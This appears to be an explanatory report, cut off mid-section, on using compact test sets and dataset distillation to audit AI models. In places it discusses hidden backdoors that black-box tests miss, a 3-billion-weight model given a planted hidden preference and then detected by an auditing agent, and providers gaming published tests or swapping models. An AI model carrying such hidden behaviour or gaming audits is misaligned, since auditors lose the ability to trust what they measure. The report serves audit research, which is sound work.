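# Compact behavioural test sets for auditing AI models: accuracy, leakage and gaming

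## What is a compact behavioural test set, and what would an auditor use it for?

A compact behavioural test set is a small collection of inputs for an AI model, used in place of a much larger test of the model's behaviour. Its makers may pick the inputs from the larger test or generate new ones, and they often publish them with the answers that one particular model gave. Such sets interest regulators, customers and researchers who want to check a model but can only send it inputs and read its outputs.

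In this report, a model is something that turns inputs into outputs. A large language model takes a piece of text (the prompt) and produces more text in reply, usually with some randomness. For each prompt x, the model gives every possible answer y a probability, written P(y|x), and the software that runs the model draws one answer from that distribution. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers even if the model hasn't changed.

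An item is one test input with its scoring rule or expected answer. *Tiny QA Benchmark++* (2025) is a collection of very small synthetic test packs for quick and frequent checks. Its items are simple. One in a 40-item French pack is the question "Combien font 5 + 7 ?", with 12 as the expected answer. A benchmark is a fixed collection of items with a common way of scoring, so that people can compare models. Here, "the full benchmark" means the large test whose result a compact test set should approximate.

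The provider is the organisation that trains the model or serves it to users. In an audit, someone other than the provider checks the model against a stated claim or rule. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) divide such work into verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures a system's properties. A compact test set can be used for either. But Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for work with deep and secure access to non-public information, so running 100 public prompts against a model would not be an audit in their sense.

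How much an auditor can learn about a model depends on their access to it. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves) and internal computations, and can train the model further.

Benchmark builders and auditors also tend to choose their items differently. Benchmark builders usually sample from a larger dataset, so the benchmark inherits that dataset's mix of item types. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) contrasts this with test suites and audits, whose designers first decide which kinds of case matter and then choose items to cover them. Some balance the items across sensitive categories to see whether a system does worse for one group than another. Others look for pairs of nearly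 identical examples where the system gets only one right. Test suites and audits are meant to find where a system fails, and a set that matches a benchmark's average score may be poor at that because it inherits the benchmark's mix of cases.

### A hundred prompts in place of ten thousand

Suppose a provider claims that its model scores 80% on a benchmark of 10,000 items. Few outsiders will run all 10,000, so the provider publishes 100 prompts, a scoring rule, and the answers its model gave to those prompts on a stated date. Those answers are called the recorded answers, and the model that gave them is called the reference model.

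This set is public, so anyone can have a copy. The auditor sends the prompts, normally through the provider's API (application programming interface, which lets outside software reach a model on the provider's servers), and scores the responses. The provider is still involved in most of the test, since it chose the prompts, recorded the reference answers, and runs the machines that receive the auditor's queries.

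### Three ways to reproduce a model's outputs

People who propose such a set may claim that it "reproduces" the model's behaviour. The word can mean three different things, which we call replay, score prediction and imitation.

In **replay**, the set stores the reference model's answers and the auditor compares new answers with them. Auditors use it to check identity (is this the model the provider says it is?) and change (is it still the model from last month?). *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies the identity check. A customer pays for a named model, but the provider may quietly run a smaller one to save money, or a quantized version, which stores the weights at lower precision. A provider under heavy load might also reroute requests to a less busy variant without intending to deceive anyone. The auditor tests the hypothesis that P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x)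 for the whole range of prompts x a user would send, where P_spec is the distribution of answers y from the specified model and P_actual is the distribution from the model actually running.

The 100 recorded answers look like weak evidence. A single mismatch proves little, because the unchanged model might also have answered differently on a second try. Recording many answers to each prompt would help the provider address this. The auditor whom Cai and colleagues have in mind can typically run the specified model independently, or get it from a trusted source. Nobody outside the provider can do this when the model's weights are secret, so the auditor has to trust the provider's record of the answers.

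**Score prediction** uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, not how it is worded. The auditor marks the 100 new answers and treats the percentage that are right as an estimate of the score on all 10,000 items. If 78 are right, the estimate is about 78%, but it could be off by several points depending on which items the set contains. To judge how well a set predicts, researchers run both the set and the full test on several models and calculate the mean absolute error, which is the average gap in percentage points between the two scores. If the gaps on three models are 2, 3 and 1 points, the mean absolute error is 2 points.

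**Imitation** is the most ambitious meaning, in which a new model trained on the set comes to behave like the original. The idea comes from dataset distillation, where researchers optimise a small synthetic dataset so that training on it has much the same effect as training on far more data. An auditor might train a small copy on such a set and study the copy's internals in place of the original's. No published study appears to have tested a distilled dataset as an audit suite for a large language model, so claims about this use currently have to rely on evidence from other settings.

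A set can succeed in one of these senses and fail in the others. If 100 questions are so easy that every model gets them all right, the set would not help predict scores, but the phrasing of the answers might still reveal which model wrote them. If the provider releases an update that rewords every answer but gets exactly as many right, replay raises an alarm even though the score has not changed. Training examples that work well for imitation may not be sensible exam questions. When a provider says that its 100 prompts reproduce the model, an auditor should ask in which of the three senses this has been shown.

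### Why auditors want small sets

The plainest reason to use a compact test set is cost. Going from 10,000 prompts to 100 removes 99% of the queries, and roughly 99% of the bill if the items are of similar length. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators who test the commercially available version of a model may also run into caps on the rate of queries, which can keep them from getting a statistically significant result.

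Auditors are also short of time. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most external evaluations, but the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. A ready-made set is attractive under such a deadline, but Charnock and colleagues consider this kind of testing shallow. They say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually fall back on existing tools and find only the obvious problems.

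Small test sets are easy to share and repeat. Two regulators in different countries can run the same file on the same day and compare results, which is much harder if each has its own test harness and budget. Repetition matters because providers keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want automated monitoring of fast-changing features such as API behaviour to run alongside slower, deeper reviews. Running a hundred prompts every night would suit that kind of monitoring well.

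The provider also does not have to hand over its weights. Providers have legitimate concerns about doing so. Charnock and colleagues list theft of weights, tampering and reverse engineering among the dangers of deeper access, and note that an outsider can work out details of a model's architecture even from the probabilities it assigns to its output words. They think companies can probably manage these risks. But a public set of prompts avoids most of the negotiation over access, which matters a lot when a provider is reluctant.

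### What black-box tests cannot show

The best-known case against relying on tests of this kind comes from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They distinguish two more sorts of access besides black-box and white-box. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each output. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the provider built and deployed the system: documentation, code, training data, the results of internal tests. (The labels are not settled. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), "grey-box" means possession of logs and system prompts without the model's internals, which is closer to what a business customer has.)

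Drawing on existing research, they argue that a model accepts so many possible inputs that evaluators can try only a tiny fraction and have to guess which ones matter. This makes black-box methods unreliable for finding failures that typical test sets miss, such as backdoors, where a hidden trigger in the input sets off behaviour that is otherwise absent. An auditor with only black-box access also cannot study the parts of a system separately. If the system refuses a dangerous request, the refusal might come from the model itself or from a filter in front of it, and the distinction matters if somebody later removes the filter.

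A pass can also be misleading, because a system can satisfy a simple statistical test for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning. Casper and colleagues add that developers who know the tests can make this worse by changing the model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the flaw. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve the problem, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they actually reached them. A failed item also gives the provider little information about how to fix the model, and the obvious remedy of training on the failed examples may not address the cause.

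Most of these objections apply equally to the 10,000-item benchmark and the 100 prompts, so an auditor who distrusts black-box testing gains little by doing a hundred times more of it. Two objections are stronger against the compact set, because fewer items cover less and because publishing them lets the provider and everyone else see exactly which cases will count.

According to Casper and colleagues, anyone who can query a model can run test sets and try attacks by hand, but an auditor needs deeper access to use the model's gradients (which show how small changes to the input would alter the output) to search for failures efficiently, or to fine-tune the model to bring out dormant harmful abilities. The standard objection to deeper access is that it puts the provider's secrets at risk. To address this, they propose "de facto white-box access", which lets the auditor run any process on the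 model but not copy its parameters.

More recent work mostly refines this position. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. They suggest AL1, black-box access with minimal information, for a minor update or a new model that poses little systemic risk. AL2 adds grey-box access and substantial information, for a significant jump in capabilities. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for the largest jumps or for cases where the decision to deploy depends on the result. They are more favourable to black-box access than the 2024 paper, partly because they define it more broadly. Their version can include a model without its safety training, or the model's written reasoning, which is more access than an auditor has when sending 100 prompts to a public API.

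Evaluators have since begun to debate testing models before they are finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version could not have caught problems like the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It proposes placing outside evaluators inside the company developing the model, with the same access as employees. Apollo is seeking such a role, so it has an interest in the proposal, but the point about timing does not depend on that.

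Companies have partly met it. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that in October 2026 Anthropic gave company hardware, office space and access to internal tools to six staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. METR may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. This is the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

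OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, on tighter terms. Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and choose which staff its assessors may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more positive in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but he also judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

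Results from 100 prompts are weak evidence compared with what six people with company laptops can find. But only a few organisations get that kind of access, and the companies choose which ones. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* defines the typical black-box investigator as an external regulator or an incident-response team that arrives after something has gone wrong. A good compact test set may be one of the few checks that these investigators and ordinary customers can run without asking permission.

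### The risks of sharing the set

Sharing a test set can leak information. Anyone who has the set can study the model's recorded answers or train on them, and prompts derived from private training data may carry traces of that data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a similar concern as the reason for bringing evaluators inside the company: some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic will not publish it.

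If the test set is shared, the provider can also train its model on the 100 prompts, either deliberately or because they appear in text it has collected from the web. The model's score on those prompts then rises, while its score on the 10,000-item benchmark may hardly change.

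## How can a small synthetic dataset reproduce a model's behaviour?

The most ambitious sense of "reproduce" is imitation. Researchers have worked on something close to it since 2018, when Wang and colleagues coined the term "dataset distillation". They wanted a handful of synthetic examples that could replace a large training dataset. Researchers use these examples to train a new model, not to test one, and then check how well the model handles real data.

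Most work on dataset distillation concerns images. A distilled dataset might hold ten artificial pictures of each kind of object in place of a thousand or more photographs. Whether 100 synthetic prompts could replace a much larger set of prompts for a language model depends on what the distillation procedure optimises.

### Two nested loops

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, written θ, to reduce a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on some dataset. Let D be the large real dataset and S the small synthetic one. Tan, Wang and colleagues, in *Dataset Distillation by Influence Matching*, state the problem as one optimisation inside another:

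S* = argmin_S L(D, θ_S), where θ_S = argmin_θ L(S, θ)

Here "argmin" means the choice that makes the loss L as small as possible. The second half is the inner loop, which trains a network on the current synthetic set S to get the weights θ_S. The first half is the outer loop, which measures that network's loss on the real data, then alters the examples in S so that the next network will do better. The two loops alternate until the set stops improving.

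The simplest version takes only one training step in the inner loop. *Technical Report on Text Dataset Distillation* (2025) gives it as

argmin_x̃ ℓ(x, θ₀ − η∇ℓ(x̃, θ₀))

where x is the real data, x̃ the synthetic data, θ₀ the starting weights and η the size of the step. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training steps the opposite way.

A distilled dataset can train a model correctly even if its examples are wrong. Suppose a model has a single weight θ and answers θx to an input x, and all the real data follow the rule y = 3x. The loss is the squared error, and training takes one step from θ = 0 with η = 1/8. The single example "input 1, answer 12" is then a perfect distilled dataset, because it moves the weight to exactly 3, although 12 is the wrong answer under the real rule. But this depends on the starting weight, and a model that starts from θ = 1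 ends up at 3.75. The example "input 2, answer 6" is better because it follows the real rule and moves the weight to 3 from any starting point.

Real networks take many steps, and tracing how each pixel affects the outcome through all of them is expensive. Gradient matching avoids this by comparing the two datasets one step at a time. For the same current weights θ_t, it computes the gradient on the real data and the gradient on the synthetic data, then alters S to bring them closer:

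min_S E_θ₀ [ Σ_t Dist( ∇L(S, θ_t), ∇L(D, θ_t) ) ]

The sum runs over training steps, and E_θ₀ is an average over random starting weights. If the gradients agree at every step, the synthetic set pushes the network in the same direction as the real data would. *Effective Dataset Distillation for Spatio-Temporal Forecasting with Bi-dimensional Compression* (2026) explains that matching the final weights instead works badly because training on S often reaches a different solution than training on D.

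Trajectory matching compares longer stretches of training. The researcher first trains a network on real data and saves its weights along the way. Then they start from one saved point, θ*_t, train for N steps on the synthetic set, and compare the result with the weights that real training had reached after M steps. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, write the quantity to minimise as

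‖θ̂_{t+N} − θ*_{t+M}‖² / ‖θ*_t − θ*_{t+M}‖²

where θ̂ marks the weights after synthetic training. A value of 0 means that the synthetic steps landed exactly where the real ones did. A value of 1 means that they brought the network no closer than it was at the start.

Both methods replace the original goal with one that is easier to compute. Tan and colleagues argue that a set can match the training process closely and still produce a worse model, so they estimate the effect of S on the final weights instead. With ten images per class on Tiny-ImageNet, a standard collection of small pictures, they report 31.5% accuracy, 4.7 percentage points above a recent competing method. The resulting network still misclassifies about two-thirds of images, so it is far from a substitute for the original.

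### Behaviour Distillation

These methods all need a large dataset to compress. *Behaviour Distillation* (Lupu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't, for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state (for a simulated robot, the angles and speeds of its joints), takes an action (the forces to apply) and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions, here a neural network with weights θ. The return, J(θ), is the expected total reward from following the policy, with later rewards counting for less. Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset to start from, because the states an agent meets depend on its actions.

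The synthetic set S is a list of state-action pairs, each of which amounts to "in this state, do this". The objective is

max_S J(θ*(S)), where θ*(S) = argmin_θ L(θ, S)

The inner loop trains a policy to copy the listed actions. The outer loop alters the pairs so that the resulting policy earns a higher return.

The inner loop can involve hundreds of updates, so Lupu and colleagues did not try to trace gradients back through it. They used an evolutionary search, which only needs to know how well each candidate set turned out. They call the method HaDES, for "Hallucinating Datasets with Evolution Strategies". On the robot tasks, one generation went like this:

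1. Make 2,048 copies of the current set and add a little random noise to each. The noise comes in opposite pairs, so for every copy nudged one way there is another nudged the other way.
2. Train a policy on each copy.
3. Run each policy in the simulator and record its return.
4. Average the nudges, giving more weight to those that led to higher returns, and move the set in that direction.

They ran this for 2,000 generations. Anyone with the final set can then train a policy without using the simulator at all.

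The starting weights of the policies in step 2 matter a good deal. In the HaDES-F variant, every policy starts from the same fixed weights, so the search can tailor its examples to that one starting point, as "input 1, answer 12" does in the toy example. The HaDES-R variant uses two or more sets of starting weights and draws new ones each generation, so its examples have to work from many starting points. Lupu and colleagues expected HaDES-F to reach higher returns and HaDES-R to produce sets more useful to other people, and their experiments supported both predictions.

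The method was tested on eight tasks in Brax, a physics simulator, with sets of 64 pairs. HaDES-F matched or beat the baseline, an evolutionary search directly over the network's weights, on all eight tasks, and HaDES-R did so on six. In one task, where a humanoid has to stand up, the search found a glitch in the collision physics that threw the robot into the air and earned an extremely high return, which on its own could be mistaken for skill at standing up.

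The abstract mentions sets of just four pairs, but sets that small are enough for only some tasks. When the researchers varied the size of the set, a four-pair set for the Humanoid task gave a return as low as 1,013, about what a humanoid gets for keeping its balance without moving. Sets of 256 pairs also did worse, possibly because this kind of search works badly when there are many numbers to adjust. The researchers could not scale the method to CIFAR-10, a collection of colour pictures 32 pixels square, where even ten images contain about 31,000 numbers. A hundred prompts of 50 words, with each word stored as 3,000 numbers, would contain 15 million numbers.

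Lupu and colleagues tested whether the sets work for other networks, using two 64-pair sets for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They had evolved both sets for networks of width 512, then trained new policies on them at seven widths, 50 per width, with learning rates that spanned three orders of magnitude and between 100 and 500 passes over the data. The HaDES-R set was much more robust to these changes than the other set, on Hopper and on other tasks. But before plotting the results, the researchers discarded the worse half of the policies at each width. An auditor who trains one copy from a published set could easily get one that belongs in the discarded half, and could not tell without the simulator.

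### A good policy is not a record of one model

Lupu and colleagues state that their set summarises an expert policy for the task, and that they aim for high return rather than reproducing a specific expert's behaviour. They give two reasons for not using an expert in their procedure. Data from an expert may be unavailable or hard to compress, for instance if the expert is erratic or idiosyncratic. Imitation errors also compound, because one mistake takes the imitator into a situation the expert never faced, where it is more likely to make another. The total error can therefore grow with the square of the number of steps, and a heavily compressed set would cause more mistakes from the start.

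Optimising a set for task performance is sensible when training robots, but an auditor usually wants to know about a model's idiosyncrasies. Suppose a provider's model gives sound medical advice but also steers people towards one insurer. If the provider optimises the set only for sound medical advice, the objective doesn't reward preserving the steering, and a copy trained on the set could show no sign of it. Such a set is evidence that 100 examples can teach the task, but it is not a record of how the provider's model behaved.

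For a record, the outer loop would need a different target, namely the answers of the particular reference model:

min_S E_x [ Dist( P_S(y|x), P_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here P_ref describes the reference model's answers and P_S those of a copy trained on S. The average is over the prompts x that users might send. Even then, the copy would be trustworthy only for the kinds of prompt in the average. If the average left out questions about insurance, the copy could still lose the steering.

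### What distilled images show about vision models

*Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann, 2025) provides the best evidence that distilled data can help to diagnose a model. A pre-trained vision model turns a picture into a long list of numbers, from which a simple classifier called a linear probe can learn to name the object. The paper's method distils one synthetic image per class for training such probes. At each step, it draws a random classifier, computes its gradients on real and synthetic images, and adjusts the synthetic images to make the two gradients point in similar directions.

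The images work well as training data. On ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, a probe on DINO-v2 reached 75.0% accuracy when trained on 1,000 synthetic images. Training on all 1.3 million photographs gave 83.0%, and training on one random photograph per class gave 50.3%.

The researchers then tested whether images distilled through one of four models (CLIP, DINO-v2, EVA-02 and MoCo-v3) would work for the others. They separately measured each pair's similarity by how often the two models agree on which pictures are near neighbours. For each source model, the ranking of the other three by accuracy matches their ranking by similarity. Images made with DINO-v2 retained 95.5% of normal accuracy on EVA-02, the model most similar to it, while images made with CLIP retained only 46.6% on MoCo-v3, the least similar pair. However, four models is a small sample, and accuracy also depends on the direction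 of transfer, as images made with MoCo-v3 retained 57.2% on CLIP.

They also studied spurious cues, which are features that accompany the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with it. In the Spawrious dataset, each of four dog breeds always appears against its own background in training (bulldogs in forests, corgis in deserts) and against a different one in the test. With the full training set, a probe on DINO-v2 scored 78% on the test and one on MoCo-v3 scored 36%, where guessing would give 25%. The distilled images suggest a reason for the gap, since those made with DINO-v2 show recognisable dogs, while those made with MoCo-v3 show little recognisable except the background.

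This is promising audit evidence because it points to a reason for a failure as well as the failure itself. But the researchers already knew that MoCo-v3 had failed when they looked at its pictures, and they did not test whether people could predict such failures from the pictures alone. The method also requires white-box access because it sends gradients through the vision model.

### How much of the gain comes from the data?

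Several groups have questioned whether distilled datasets are as good as they are said to be, mainly because of their soft labels. A hard label names one class, such as "wolf", while a soft label gives a trained teacher model's probabilities for all the classes, such as 70% wolf, 25% husky and 5% everything else. Whatever image it is paired with, a soft label gives the new network a lot of information about how the teacher distinguishes between classes. The closest equivalent for a language model would be to publish the probabilities behind each recorded answer as well as its text.

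Qin and colleagues showed in 2024 that randomly chosen photographs, given enough soft labels, trained networks about as well as images from SRe2L, a leading distillation method at the time. *DD-Ranking* (2025) compared distilled images with randomly chosen real ones under the same labels and training settings. With soft labels, the random images produced better results in most cases. Even images of pure noise with a teacher's soft labels trained networks that did far better than guessing.

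*Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on ImageNet-1k with three kinds of label. With "repeated" soft labels, the teacher supplies new probabilities for every altered version of an image during training. The figures below are accuracies with 50 images per class. RDED is another distillation method.

| Training images | Hard labels | Fixed soft labels | Repeated soft labels |
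|---|---|---|---|
| SRe2L | 9.8% | 27.6% | 52.6% |
| RDED | 38.5% | 38.8% | 54.4% |
| Random photographs | 28.5% | 48.5% | 58.1% |
| Full dataset, hard labels | 62.5% | – | – |

The choice of images makes a difference of almost 29 points with hard labels but under 6 points with repeated soft labels, where the random photographs perform better.

Training settings also affect accuracy. Most methods use augmentation (cropping, flipping or mixing the images during training). When *DD-Ranking* removed it, the accuracy of RDED at ten images per class fell from 42.0% to 15.3%. Published figures for the same method can therefore differ a lot. For RDED with ten images per class and hard labels, Dey and colleagues report 14.3% on ImageNet-1k, while Cazenavette, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Distillation via Drifting*, report 22.1% with the same type of network.

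The synthetic images do contribute to accuracy. Cazenavette, Quan and colleagues retrained every method with identical settings. Among methods that start from random noise, theirs reached 27.0% accuracy with ten images per class and hard labels, compared with 11.7% for the next best. Its lead was about 10 percentage points with fixed soft labels and about 5 with repeated ones. *DD-Ranking* also found that trajectory matching beat random selection by 31 points on CIFAR-10's small images, with ten images per class.

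A copy trained on the provider's 100 optimised prompts may imitate the model well more because of the recorded answers than because of the choice of prompts. The provider can test this by training another copy on 100 ordinary prompts, with the same kind of recorded answers and the same training settings. If the second copy is just as good, optimising the prompts did not improve the imitation.

### Why good training examples can be poor test items

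There is little reason to expect the distilled examples to work if an auditor uses them directly as test questions instead of training a copy on them. In the toy example, "input 1, answer 12" is perfect for training, but a test that used it would mark the correct model wrong.

Yang and colleagues tested one representative distillation method from each of four families on CIFAR-10 and found distilled images with pixel values outside the range that a real picture can have. Clipping the images from one method back into that range reduced the accuracy of the network trained on them from 58% to 44%. Adding between 2 and 50 real images per class to ten distilled ones sometimes made the network worse.

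In the experiment most relevant to auditors, Yang and colleagues reversed the usual procedure by training a network on real pictures for 300 iterations and testing it on distilled pictures along the way. By iteration 150, the network recognised 100% of the images from two of the four distillation methods, and its score on the other two had levelled off at about 70 to 80%, but its accuracy on real test pictures was still rising. An auditor using only the distilled pictures could therefore not have distinguished the network at iteration 150 from the better one at iteration 300. Yang and colleagues conclude that distilled data mostly capture what a network learns early in training. The study is from 2024 and covers small image networks, so its findings may not hold for newer methods, but nothing in the training objective would prevent the problem.

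Distillation favours examples that move an untrained network towards good performance, and it never compares finished models. An easy, typical example may train a network very well, but a test item helps tell models apart only if some get it right and others get it wrong. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on the full benchmark and all get 100% on the compact set. The compact set then has a mean absolute error of 30 points and can't rank the models.

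To predict scores, a test set T needs an objective of this kind:

min_T E_m | s_T(m) − s_B(m) |

where s_T(m) is model m's score on the compact set, s_B(m) is its score on the full benchmark, and the average runs over many finished models, including ones that played no part in building the set. To check identity, the designer would instead look for prompts on which the reference model's answers differ as much as possible from those of every plausible substitute. Neither objective involves training anything on the items.

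Matching averages also causes a problem for audits of discrimination. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) notes that ordinary distillation matches a single summary of all the data, which is skewed towards the majority groups. Networks trained on the distilled data can do worse for some demographic groups than for others. An auditor who studied such a network could not tell whether an unfair result came from the provider's model or from the compression. The score-prediction objective above has a similar weakness, because a set can satisfy it by getting the overall score right even if it gets every minority group's score wrong.

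*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) comes nearest to providing a synthetic set with a testing objective. It tested which language models best predict people's choices between two sentences. It took natural sentences, such as "Luke has a ton of experience with winning", and replaced words one at a time until two models made opposite predictions, so at least one had to be wrong about people's choices. These pairs separated the models more sharply than natural sentences did, and the weakest models scored well below the 50% expected from guessing.

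Sentences built to expose a model's weaknesses are very useful for ranking models but not for estimating an ordinary score, because a model that does worse than chance on them may do perfectly well on everyday text. A compact test set that has to predict a benchmark score needs items that separate models, along with enough ordinary items to keep the score realistic.

### Has anyone tried this on language models?

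No published study appears to have audited a large language model with a distilled dataset, though some papers use similar methods to produce training data. *Transferable text data distillation by trajectory matching* (2025) applies trajectory matching to instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a language model to follow requests. Its synthetic data beat a selection of real examples by at most 2.7%. *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* (2025) takes a similar approach using gradients. In some papers, such as *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026), "benchmark distillation" means selecting existing items from a benchmark, not synthesising new ones.

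Scale may also be an obstacle, since large language models have billions of weights. Dey and colleagues found that on ResNet-18, an image network with only about 11 million weights, the trajectory-matching loss stayed at about 0.999 whichever images they used. A loss of 1 means no progress towards the target, so the method had almost no signal for improving the images.

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) ran the closest language-model audit, distilling the difference between two models instead of a dataset. They gave a model with about 3 billion weights a hidden preference for either owls or the soft drink Fanta. The model showed the preference when asked about animals or drinks and otherwise behaved like the base model it came from. They then trained a small add-on for the unmodified base model so that the two together would match the modified model's output probabilities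 on 5,000 ordinary prompts. The add-on had about 4 million adjustable numbers, too few to reproduce every difference between the models, so it tended to learn the strongest consistent difference, which was the hidden preference.

The preference then began to show in ordinary answers. Petri, an automated auditing agent that was not told what to look for, found the owl preference in 37% of its sessions with the original model and 70% with the add-on. For Fanta, the figure rose from 33% to 100%. Larger add-ons and full copies also learned the preference, but Petri detected it much less often, in at most 17% of sessions for owls and 47% for Fanta.

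The most useful copy for this audit mentioned Fanta far more than the original model does, so an auditor who took it for a faithful imitation would misjudge the original. The method also needs the base model's weights and the suspect model's full output probabilities, which a published file of 100 prompts and answers doesn't include.

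## How closely does a small test set match a full benchmark?

A test set that only has to predict a benchmark score can use real items from the benchmark instead of synthetic ones. The simplest method is to pick items at random, such as 100 from a benchmark of 10,000. Researchers have spent several years looking for better methods, but random selection has been surprisingly hard to beat.

### Picking items at random

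Suppose a model would get 60% of the 10,000 items right. A random set of 100 should contain about 60 items that the model can answer, but it might easily contain 55 or 66. The standard error measures the typical size of this miss. For a true score p and a set of k items, it is

√(p(1 − p)/k) = √(0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. About two-thirds of random sets give a score within one standard error of the truth and about 95% within two, so an auditor could see anything from 50% to 70%.

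This formula treats the benchmark as endless. For a benchmark of N items, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, replace 1/√k with the factor

c(k) = √((N − k)/(k(N − 1)))

With N = 10,000 and k = 100, the correction lowers c(k) from 0.1 to 0.0995, and the error still rounds to 4.9 points. The correction matters only when the test set contains a large part of the benchmark. Accuracy therefore depends mainly on the number of items in the test set, and 100 items from a benchmark of a million would be about as accurate as 100 from 10,000.

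For the provider that claims 80%, the standard error is 4.0 points. An auditor who counts 74 right answers has little reason to doubt the claim, but one who counts 68 has reason to doubt it. Halving the error takes about four times as many items, and getting within 2 points of the true score with 95% confidence would take about 1,400 items.

Most papers in this field report the mean absolute error, which for random sets is about 0.8 times the standard error. For a model that scores 60%, a random set of 100 items has a mean absolute error of about 3.9 points, so a method for selecting 100 items should have a smaller error than that.

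All of this assumes that nobody chooses among the random sets based on the scores. If the provider drew 128 sets and published the one on which its model scored highest, a model with a true score of 80% would appear to score about 90%.

### Picking items by past results

Choosing items at random wastes some queries. If models nearly always get two items both right or both wrong, an auditor learns little from asking the second one. Anchor Points, which Vivek and colleagues published in 2024, uses past results to group items whose scores correlate strongly across models, then keeps the most central item of each group. If a group contains 300 of a benchmark's 10,000 items, its representative counts for 3% of the estimated score.

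Benchmarks seem to contain a lot of this redundancy. In *SparseEval*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) sorted items into five clusters according to which models got them right. Items within a cluster were very similar, and the clusters were also considerably similar to each other.

But clustering can be erratic. When Zhang, Guo and colleagues ran Anchor Points on ARC, a benchmark of science questions, its mean absolute error rose from 2.3 points with 80 items to 10.6 points with 100. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the same increase in items raised the error from 2.0 to 7.9 points.

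### Item response theory

Several later methods borrow from item response theory, which comes from the study of human exams. It gives each test-taker an ability θ, and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a. Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, use the common two-parameter version, in which the probability of a right answer is

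P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering that item correctly. The item's discrimination determines how steeply that chance rises as ability increases.

Some answers reveal more about a model's ability than others. The Fisher information of an item measures how much:

I = a²P(1 − P)

For an item with discrimination a = 2 and difficulty b = 1, a model with ability 1 has P = 0.5, so the information is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. A model with ability 3 has P = 0.98, and the information falls to about 0.07 because the model was almost certain to get the item right. Lower discrimination has a similar effect. If a were 0.5, the item's information for the first model would be only 0.06, and it would take 16 such items to replace the original one.

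Information adds up across items, whether or not the items are identical, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total. A hundred copies of the example item would give a standard error of about 0.1 for the first model and about 0.4 for the stronger one. A test set that separates today's average models well can therefore give an imprecise estimate for a much better model.

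Adaptive testing is one way around this, where the tester updates the ability estimate after each answer and then picks the most informative item for that estimate. It suits an auditor with a large private store of items, but not a provider that publishes one fixed list of 100.

The best-known method for choosing a fixed list of items is tinyBenchmarks, which Polo and colleagues published in 2024. It fits an item response model to past results, clusters items with similar parameters and keeps one item from each cluster. When a new model answers these items, the method estimates the model's ability and uses that estimate to predict its answers to the other items. It then combines the prediction with a weighted score on the items the model answered. Polo and colleagues reported that 100 items, about 1% of the original benchmark, predicted scores to within about 2%.

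Metabench (Kipnis et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to several benchmarks at once, removing items that repeat information from other items.

### Why a few random sets go badly wrong

Later comparisons have been less favourable to these methods. In November 2026, Ling and colleagues ran the broadest one, testing their own method, BestRand, against six others on 70 benchmarks. They first asked why random choice usually works well but occasionally fails badly.

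Their explanation is that models tend to find the same items hard. Many models have similar designs and overlapping training data, and some learn from the outputs of others. If a random set happens to contain too many easy items, nearly every model gets too high a score on it. Ling and colleagues call this the common shift. If every model has the same spread of scores across items, σ, and every pair of models has the same correlation, ρ, the standard deviation of the common shift across M models is

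s = c(k) σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

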